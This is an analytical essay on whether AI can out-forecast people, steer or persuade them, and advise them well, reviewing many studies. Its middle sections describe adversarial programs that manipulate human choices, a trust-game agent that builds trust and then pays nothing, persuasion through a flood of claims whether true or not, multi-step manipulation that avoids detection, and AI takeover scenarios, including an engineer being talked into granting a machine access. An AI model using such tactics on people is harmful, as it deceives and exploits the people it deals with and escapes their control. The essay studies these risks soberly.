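If forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, AI systems will level off soon after overtaking them. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves, Duncan Watts and David Pennock, gave an early reason to think forecasters are that close. It compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, the model used only which team was at home and how many games each had won recently. For films, it used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it. The markets drew on the knowledge of thousands of people with money at stake, but their typical error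 was only about 3 percent smaller than the models' for football and 6 percent smaller for films.

We would expect extra knowledge to add little near a ceiling, but the markets and the models could also have missed the same things. Salganik, who later led the Fragile Families Challenge, had already tested the randomness of success more directly with Peter Dodds and Watts. In their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song.

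A song's success varied widely between worlds. One song that ranked 26th among listeners who couldn't see download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. A few early downloads made a song look popular, which brought it more downloads.

This resembles asking a person the same question twice, with a whole society in place of the person. The songs were the same and the listeners came from the same pool, so nobody could have predicted which world would favour which song, however much they knew about the music or about people's tastes in general. But once a song has taken an early lead, anyone who can see the download counts can predict that it will probably do well.

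In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Watts and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread. They had a great deal of data on the posts, the users and how far each user's earlier posts had spread, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. Better models might have explained more, so the researchers also simulated posts spreading through a network whose rules they knew. Predictions there could be very accurate if every post was equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing it was. Even small errors in that knowledge greatly reduced the best possible accuracy.

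Songs and posts may be unusually hard to predict, because people choose among many similar options and copy one another within minutes. An election usually has a few serious candidates, and pollsters can ask voters about their plans months ahead. These experiments show that social influence can make a result unpredictable, but they don't measure how unpredictable elections or wars are.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction needs to be more precise, since they don't say how much credit an AI should get for correcting minor human faults such as poor calibration.

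The results so far don't support critics who say events have already disproved this prediction. AI systems have caught up with trained people, which we would expect if AI were about to overtake them, but also if both were approaching the same ceiling.

### Why sport may be a misleading test

Scott Alexander answered Reeves in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. His first argument is that nobody designs wars or elections to be close, whereas sports leagues keep games even because few people would watch if they already knew the winner.

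He also argues that 3 percent is less trivial than it sounds. In football, adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the typical error by 0.8 points. Using the market instead reduced it by another 0.4 points, so all the other information in the market reduced the error half as much as the teams' records did.

Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They looked separately at games between a team that had won most of its recent games and one that had lost most of them, and the market's advantage over the simple model was still small. Alexander is not convinced, and one good reason for doubt is that they picked these lopsided games by the teams' records, which the simple model already used. Games that are lopsided because a star player was injured that morning would be a fairer test of what other information the market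 reflects.

His defence of the film result is weaker. He suggests that a 6 percent improvement is pretty good on a logarithmic scale, which the study used because films' takings vary so much. But if the simple model is typically wrong by a factor of two, predicting $10 million for a film that makes $20 million, a 6 percent improvement on that scale reduces the error to a factor of 1.92 and raises the prediction only to about $10.4 million.

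Alexander also thinks some questions may leave much more room for skill. He suggests that someone who fully understood both AI and economics might know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer may also depend on wars, laws and elections that haven't happened yet, and it's hard to see how understanding economics would reveal those.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

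Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus scores to estimate how good AI could get at forecasting. Always answering 50 percent scores about −20, an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of outstanding forecasters, at between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how far above the best people the best possible AI would score.

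1. The AI improves on people by as much as the markets of 2010 improved on simple models. This gives a score of 56.
2. The AI improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals. This gives 65.
3. The AI is as far above people as chess programs are above chess champions. A program can now give a top player a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He reckons that this is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals and gets about 85.

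He converts these scores into probabilities by imagining a prediction market that puts an event at 50 percent. If the event happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 percent, depending on the anchor.

#### How well do the anchors hold?

The first anchor depends on converting the errors in the 2010 study into Brier scores. The football errors, which were between 13 and 15, are almost certainly points on the scoreboard, as when a team expected to win by 3 wins by 16. Alexander calls them percentage points, but a typical error of 13 percentage points in predicting who wins would mean a Brier score of about 0.02, and by his own figures sports markets score about 0.21. The comparison between 0.8 and 0.4 still works, but there is no simple way to convert those errors into a Brier score on questions about wars.

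The second and third anchors depend on Samotsvety's score. The team's own published record suggests 50, but a reviewer told Alexander that 40 would be more realistic. That would shrink its lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5. The second anchor would fall from 65 to 45, below Alexander's original score for Samotsvety, and the third would fall from 85 to about 55.

Another problem, as Alexander points out, is that the scale is logarithmic, so 20 points near the bottom represent more improvement in forecasting than 20 points higher up. He thinks most of the distortion is below zero, where it wouldn't affect his anchors much. He also says he relied partly on AI for the rough calculations behind the scores.

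Some of his readers objected to the chess comparison because a chess program can practise against itself millions of times and a forecaster can't. He replied, reasonably, that he was asking how far people are from perfect play, however a machine gets there. Chess is still a doubtful guide, because forecasters fall short of a perfect score partly through facts they haven't been told and events that nobody has yet caused, and better thinking can't fix that. In chess, both players can see the whole board and the rules leave nothing to chance, so any gap between a champion and perfect play is learning error.

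So the anchors are best read as illustrations of what different amounts of progress would look like. They give no strong reason to prefer 62 percent to 54, and Alexander says the true figure could be outside that range.

### How a small gain can be superhuman

Moving from 50 to 54 percent sounds like very little, partly because the figure is an average over the events that happened, which a forecaster can't identify in advance. Suppose a well-calibrated AI considers many questions that the market puts at 50 percent, and gives half of them a probability of q and the other half 1 − q. Of the events that then happen, a share q had been given probability q and a share 1 − q had been given probability 1 − q, so their average probability is q² + (1 − q)². This equals 54 percent when q is about 64 percent.

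| Anchor | Average probability given to events that happen | What the AI says about each question | How often it picks the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 54% | 64% or 36% | 64% |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 56% | 67% or 33% | 67% |
| Chess programs against champions | 62% | 74% or 26% | 74% |

If Alexander interprets his figures correctly, the best possible AI would be right on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that the market puts at about 50 percent, which is far better than any human forecaster. The market is least sure about these questions, so they leave the most room for improvement. The AI could gain almost nothing on an event that the market already puts at 99 percent.

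Even a forecaster who picked the right side only 54 percent of the time could build a large lead over everyone else by making enough predictions. If it bet $10 at even odds on each one, it would have lost money overall 28 percent of the time after ten bets, and nobody could tell it from a lucky guesser. After 1,000 independent bets, it would be ahead more than 99 percent of the time, with an average profit of $800. A government deciding whether to prepare for one particular war would gain much less from the same edge, because it makes that decision only once.

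Unlike most people, machines can make those 1,000 predictions. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A developer behind another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat it on the same scale because his AI had already made most of the easy profits.

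Speed can also raise the ceiling, because a fast AI has time to look up facts that a person would skip. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board for one Metaculus Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. A human forecaster could have done either, but probably couldn't do that much research for every question. So some of what looks like better judgment may come from having more information.

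The next few years should show which view of the ceiling is more accurate. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the best AI systems at about 31 on the Metaculus scale, gaining 0.9 points a month, and the top professionals at 36. At that rate the AI systems would reach the first anchor, 56, in late 2028 and the third, 85, in the middle of 2031. If they stop improving in the high thirties but keep getting better at other difficult tasks, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

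## Does predicting people allow an AI to steer them?

A forecaster can predict an election correctly without being able to change it, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that an AI could manage people's choices better than people do. To steer a person, an AI has to know how she would respond to each possible message or offer, and at least one of them has to change her choice.

Suppose a shop has 100 regular customers and 100 occasional ones, but only 100 coupons. Each week, 90 percent of the regulars buy something without a coupon and 92 percent with one. Among the occasional customers, 20 percent buy something without a coupon and 30 percent with one. The regulars' choices are easier to predict, but giving them the coupons produces only two extra sales, compared with ten if the coupons go to the occasional customers.

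Someone can be perfectly predictable but impossible to steer, like a strict vegetarian who will refuse steak however the waiter describes it. Some steering also needs hardly any prediction. An employer who triples the pay for Sunday shifts will probably fill them without knowing who will volunteer, but that takes money, which a clever AI doesn't automatically have.

### How much does matching messages to people gain?

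Suppose a campaign has two messages. Message A moves half the population 8 points towards the campaign's position, and message B moves them 2 points. For the other half it is the reverse. If everyone gets the same message, the average gain is 5 points. If the campaign instead guesses which message suits each person, and is right with probability a, the average gain is

8a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 6a

| How the campaign chooses | Share of people who get the message that suits them | Average gain |
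|---|---|---|
| One message for everyone | 50% | 5.00 points |
| Matching with 66% accuracy | 66% | 5.96 points |
| Matching with 98% accuracy | 98% | 7.88 points |
| Perfect matching | 100% | 8.00 points |

Raising accuracy from 66 to 98 percent cuts errors by a factor of 17 but increases the campaign's effect by only about a third. A new message that moved everyone by 8 points would do as well as perfect matching, without requiring any information about individuals. Matching would help less if people responded more alike. If the better message for each person gained 5.5 points and the worse one 4.5, matching with 98 percent accuracy would gain 5.48 points, compared with 5 for a single message.

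Finding such a message also takes prediction, but only of average effects, which language models already predict fairly well. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can write many candidate replies and select the most persuasive. Writing more drafts can partly make up for mediocre prediction. Suppose the average effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 drafts will typically be about 2.5 points better than the average draft. A system whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects would gain half of that, about 1.25 points, by choosing the draft it rates highest. With 10,000 drafts, it would gain about 1.9 points.

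### Steering people in simple games

Laboratory games allow a cleaner test of whether a better model of people makes them easier to steer. The economist Richard Thaler coined the term "choice architecture" for influencing choices without changing what the options are worth, usually by applying general psychological principles. Dan and Loewenstein (*From choice architecture to choice engineering*, 2019) asked whether mathematical models of how people choose would work better than those principles.

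They proposed a game in which a player chooses between two options 100 times and sometimes wins a small reward. The designer wants the player to choose option 1 as often as possible, but has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to assign them. The player sees only whether her choice earned a reward.

Dan and Loewenstein first simulated a player that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward, a model known as Q-learning. A common-sense schedule, with option 1's rewards at the beginning and option 2's at the end, led this player to choose option 1 in 55 percent of trials. A schedule optimised for Q-learning raised that to 64 percent, and one that also reacted to each choice reached 70 percent. The equivalent schedules optimised for CATIE, a different model of learning, reached only 53 and 52 percent respectively, slightly below the common-sense schedule.

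In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried the reactive approach on people. They first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played the game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network, rewarding the adversary whenever the network chose the target option. When the adversary played 157 new people, they chose the target 70 percent of the time.

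In simulations, the adversary assigned rewards to the other option mostly when the player was unlikely to choose it, so she rarely saw them. If she did choose the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tried the other option once and went back to the target if they got no reward. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other option on the next trial, just after they had switched back.

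This kind of steering did depend on good prediction. In simulations, an adversary trained on a model that imitated people got that model to choose the target 76 percent of the time, while one trained on Q-learning got it to do so only 58 percent of the time. The steering also made people easier to predict. If players would otherwise have split their choices evenly, someone who knew only that would have guessed right half the time. With the adversary steering them, always guessing "target" would have been right 70 percent of the time.

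Dezfouli and colleagues tested two other games. In one, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. A program reordered the shapes without seeing how the player responded, and the average number of errors in 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with a partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back.

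Dezfouli and colleagues had a program play the partner. When they trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to win the player's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. When they trained it to equalise earnings instead, it brought the two sides' totals closer together. The same method steered people towards a fair or an unfair result, depending on the goal its designers set.

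Dan and Loewenstein turned their reward game into a competition in which research teams submitted schedules to test on people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the most successful approach used a mathematical model rather than general psychological principles. According to Technion UK (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the most effective schedule used CATIE. CATIE had been the wrong model for the simulated player in 2019, but it apparently described real people well enough to produce the winning schedule.

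These games were unusually favourable to the manipulator. In the reward game, both options had the same number of rewards and each reward was worth a cent, so players had little reason to resist being steered to one. The program also controlled everything that happened after each choice, whereas someone choosing a mortgage can compare other offers, ask a friend or walk away.

### AI against expert persuaders

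Persuasion gives the manipulator less control, because a persuader can change only what the other person reads or hears. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They measured the effects against a chat about a non-political topic.

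| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours of practice with the AI and feedback | 9.7 points |
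| AI limited to human speed and length | None | about 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | None | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and the persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

This advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information, not from insight into individuals. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which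 mattered more.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

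Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may make the case look strong. More claims may also make a listener more likely to hear the argument that appeals to her. If so, a persuader can make many claims instead of predicting which one will work. In the campaign example, a persuader who doesn't know which message suits a listener can send both. If she responds to the better one and ignores the other, she moves 8 points, the same as with perfect matching.

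*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that personalising the arguments made less difference than how developers trained and prompted the models. This may be because the models were bad at working out which arguments suited whom, or because most people respond to much the same arguments. A system that knew people better would gain a lot from personalisation only if the first explanation is correct.

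#### Persuading people to give money

The last experiment tested actions as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

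The AI was more than three times as effective as professional persuaders, but it wasn't reliable. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups who talked to human persuaders. The AI failed to persuade the other 52 percent, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

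### Plans that take many steps

Managing someone's life, or talking an official into a series of concessions, takes more than one conversation. If a plan works only when ten independent predictions are all right, a manipulator with 98 percent accuracy on each will usually succeed, while one with 66 percent accuracy almost never will.

This assumes the manipulator can't recover from a single mistake. If it can watch what happens and try again, the difference in accuracy matters much less. At 66 percent accuracy, it needs about 15 attempts on average to succeed 10 times, compared with just over 10 at 98 percent.

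Many real cases lie in between, because a failed attempt may make the other person suspicious. Suppose each wrong prediction has a one-in-five chance of ending the relationship, and otherwise the manipulator can retry the step. If its accuracy is a, its chance of eventually completing a step is a / (a + 0.2(1 − a)), and its chance of completing all ten is that number to the tenth power.

| What a wrong call does | Success with 66% accuracy | Success with 98% accuracy |
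|---|---|---|
| Ruins the plan | 1.6% | 82% |
| Has a one-in-five chance of ruining the plan | 38% | 96% |
| Wastes one of 20 permitted attempts | 96% | almost 100% |

High accuracy is most valuable to a manipulator that can't risk being caught. A music service that recommends a dull song can recommend another a few minutes later, but a swindler who asks for money too soon may be reported to the police. People can therefore protect themselves without becoming less predictable. If an official reports every suspicious request and her colleagues act on the reports, a manipulator has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

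#### Does more intelligence help with long plans?

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would have much of an advantage in long-range strategy. They argue that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be strongest at work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as designing a bridge, and much less dominant at strategies that take years to show results.

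Barak and Edelman compare a company run by an AI with one run by a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They think the first company would have little advantage, if any. They make the same comparison for an AI that tries to take control, since its opponents would have help from other AI systems. For example, an official could use another AI to check a persuasive AI's claims.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, heads of large companies 0.85, and heads of small ones 0.4. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. But companies also choose leaders for their experience and connections, and the heads of large companies did score higher than those of small ones. Differences among Swedish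 men are also weak evidence about a system far more capable than any person.

One reader of their essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long plan that gives it a big advantage, so Barak and Edelman must show that no such plan exists. That asks too much, because the AI would also have to recognise the plan before trying it. A stronger objection is that a manipulator may not need a long plan. If it can correct its course after each step, it mainly has to predict the next response, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best at short-range work. Their argument makes an elaborate secret scheme less plausible, but it does less to rule out step-by-step manipulation.

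They are also sceptical about social manipulation in general, arguing that an advantage in intelligence helps little when you try to persuade a dog to give up a bone. But the dog may well drop the bone for a piece of steak, and people, unlike dogs, can follow an argument. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that giving people more arguments, faster, does change their minds, at least for a while.

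### Would people act against their own interests?

If people are as easy to manipulate as some critics of the chaos argument think, a manipulator with many possible targets doesn't need to know which of them will give in. Suppose one person in 20 would agree to a harmful request. If a manipulator asked 100 people, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one would agree is 99.4 percent. But if only one guard has the key, the chance is 5 percent, and the manipulator needs to be more persuasive or know more about that guard.

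Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they had already dismissed an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. They would presumably say the same about a £1 donation, and the participants whose opinions Hackenburg and colleagues changed gave up nothing. The 2026 results therefore don't test the prediction as stated.

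In a fairer test, participants would lose something by giving in. For example, experimenters could offer each participant a choice between £50 and £30, and reward the persuader only if the participant took the £30. If AI got many more people to take the £30 than trained human persuaders did, that would cast serious doubt on the prediction.

But the 2026 results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human limits such as speed matter in relatively few real tasks. In text conversations about policy, AI had an effect about 50% larger than elite debaters did, but it lost this lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. So in at least one kind of persuasion, it was possible to do better than the experts, and AI did so by writing faster and at greater length.

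Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they were comparing AI with people who have simple automated tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copy and paste, so the debaters couldn't send paragraphs they had prepared. A team with a good set of prepared answers might have closed some of the gap.

### From one conversation to lasting control

Most of the effect of talking to an AI wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after talking to the AI or a canvasser about Save the Children, people received another £1. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

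A brief effect is enough when the action can't be undone. If a voter changes her mind on the morning of an election, or an engineer gives a machine access to a system it shouldn't have, regretting it months later makes little difference. Lasting control would require the manipulator to keep influencing people as each effect faded. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, strengthen it or make people tired of listening. Outside a paid study, it may also be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger even once.

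Other persuaders will also be trying to influence people. If both sides in an election use equally good AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, although the side with more money could still reach more voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could then gain influence, because they can decide which positions their systems argue for.

A system that controls people's options may not need to persuade them. The adversary in the reward game influenced players' choices without making any arguments, by deciding which ones to reward and when. The players had no other source of rewards. A company that decided which jobs, loans and flats a person heard about would have similar power over her, even if it predicted her choices only moderately well. She could weaken that power by using other sources, if she knew about them.

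## Would better prediction make better advice?

A company that decides which jobs and flats a woman hears about could help her only if it knew which ones would be good for her. Predicting which flat she will choose isn't enough, because she may underestimate how much she'll hate the commute. A digital twin that copied her choices perfectly would copy that mistake too.

To advise her well, a system has to predict how she would fare in each flat, including those she would never pick, and it needs a standard for judging which result is better. Predicting her choices helps a little, because her past choices show some of what she likes and a good adviser avoids recommending things she won't do. Suppose a strict exercise plan would improve her fitness by 10 points if she kept to it, but the chance of that is only 20 percent. A gentler plan would improve it by 4 points, with an 80 percent chance.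 The gentler plan is better advice because it gains 3.2 points on average, compared with 2 for the strict one.

### How good does an adviser have to be?

Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for forecasting and decision-making, thinks an AI adviser could be useful without being very good, because people's ordinary decisions are often poor. In *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?* he lists choices such as which job to take, which dish to order and whether to accept a salesperson's home loan. He says that doing a great job on any of them would be extremely hard, but that people usually make mediocre decisions, sometimes after a lot of agonising, and software is faster and cheaper. In 2021 he guessed that about $100 billion of work over 20 years could produce systems that beat most people on their top 10,000 decisions each year, though he called the figure incredibly rough.

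He suggests introducing such systems the way carmakers introduced self-driving, starting with features that only assist the driver. An AI adviser could begin by making suggestions and catching the occasional blunder, and later take over whole decisions.

The record of simple formulas against expert judges gives Gooen some support. But those formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could check, such as reoffending, and nobody has a comparable record of people's job choices. One of Gooen's readers proposed a website where people would describe a decision, the option they took and how they felt about it afterwards, so that others could look up similar cases. Gooen liked the idea but doubted that many people would write it all down. Even a complete record wouldn't show how the jobs people turned down would have gone.

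Gooen has since argued that AI could also outperform leading intellectuals at strategic judgment, such as deciding which research deserves priority. The thinkers he and his readers trust most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis rather than private contacts, and he sees no reason why software couldn't do the same. He concedes that people often ignore good judgment. The most popular intellectuals are arguably better at marketing than at research, and forecasting methods that beat most pundits are still niche. He expects that many people would take a while to notice if AI made those forecasts 50 percent more accurate.

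A reader objected that strategic advice is hard to test, so people may never gain enough confidence in an AI to use it. Gooen answered that people should be just as suspicious of human experts, most of whom would refuse to take a test. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help people find out whether the AI is better.

### How long it takes to recognise a better adviser

Suppose a man often has to choose between two options and picks the better one 60 percent of the time. Always following an adviser who is right 66 percent of the time would raise that rate by 6 percentage points, and following one who is right 98 percent of the time would raise it by 38. The advisers' figures assume that "from 66 to 98 percent" refers to accuracy.

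He can't see which option was better, only how his choice turned out. Suppose luck makes the better option turn out worse one time in five. If he picks the better option with probability a, the share of his choices that seem to have been right is

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

| Whose judgment he follows | Picks the better option | Seems to have been right | Decisions needed in each group to detect the gain |
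|---|---|---|---|
| His own | 60% | 56% | |
| A perfect predictor of his choices, who recommends them | 60% | 56% | No gain to detect |
| An adviser with 66% accuracy | 66% | 59.6% | About 2,950 |
| An adviser with 98% accuracy | 98% | 78.8% | About 63 |

The last column compares a group of decisions he makes alone with an equally large group he makes with the adviser. If the success rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, a standard formula puts the number needed in each at about

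n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives him an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of seeing one that doesn't exist.

If he made one such decision a day, he would need about four months to find out that the 98 percent adviser was helping him, and 16 years to find out that the 66 percent adviser was. Without the luck, he would have needed only about 1,010 decisions in each group to detect the weaker adviser's help. If he followed only a random half of the weaker adviser's advice, the gain would fall to 3 points and he would need about four times as many decisions.

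So an adviser can be worth following even if its user can never tell. A company with a million users could collect enough decisions in a day to find out, if it later asked how those decisions had turned out, but it would profit from a favourable answer. People therefore have good reason to trust a modestly better adviser only after someone independent has pooled and checked the records.

Without such records, people may trust an adviser whatever its accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss four reasoning questions with an AI that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. The AI then tried to persuade them on a fifth question. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent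 of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the AI that had always been right and 48 percent for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. These participants failed to tell the two AIs apart, which is far easier than detecting a gain of 6 points.

#### A trial in Kenyan clinics

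Even a large medical trial can be too small to show whether advice helps. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half, chosen at random, had an AI system that commented on their notes as they worked. Experts reviewed a sample of the notes and judged the treatment plans appropriate more often when the officer had the AI.

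It is unclear whether the patients benefited. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those whose officer had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured the AI, but chance could explain it. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rarer outcomes, such as deaths and hospital stays.

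The trial also supports Gooen's point that people ignore good judgment. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI issued its most serious kind of warning, and judged its advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of cases. The experts thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

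### What people do with AI advice

Members of the public seem more willing than those officers to follow an AI's suggestions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. A representative sample of 2,302 British residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions.

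People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Giving GPT-4o each person's background and survey answers raised the share who followed its advice slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

But the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up there was no detectable difference. People who said they had followed the advice did feel better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

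This doesn't show that the advice was bad. Someone who gets a suspicious mole checked has taken good advice, even if it makes her no happier. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and relied on people's own reports of what they did. A specialised system that people use repeatedly may do more for them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports more positive feelings and greater resilience among students who used Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being.

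#### Money

People may value an AI's advice highly without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be chance. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment did raise donations to Save the Children, but it had instructions to persuade people, whereas this one was only supposed to advise them.

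In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to invest an imaginary pension, with a real bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two portfolios that OpenAI models had recommended in 2024. Both models had received the same facts, but one recommended an aggressive portfolio and the other a cautious one. Afterwards, 81 percent of participants changed their investments, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway.

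People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with more risk and a higher expected return, but no detectably better return for the risk. So the choice of model affected how much risk people took with their pensions. Every participant received AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice was better than none.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The AI was weaker at adjusting spending after a change in income and at rebalancing investments.

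#### Health

A language model that answers accurately on its own may not help people answer accurately. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, but people who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. A control group, who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge, did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

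Much of the knowledge got lost in conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person left important information out of their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. A more capable system might ask better questions and explain itself more clearly. The models in this study were old by late 2026, but newer products also make serious mistakes. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies.

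#### Careers

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people set three career goals for the coming month, some with help from an AI coach called Leon. The study reports that Leon's help led to more progress, and attributes this to a sense of accountability. If that explanation is right, Leon could help people without knowing which goals were best for them.

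### Which preferences count?

All these studies need some measure of success, whether well-being, risk-adjusted return or correct diagnosis. For many personal decisions, that measure can change.

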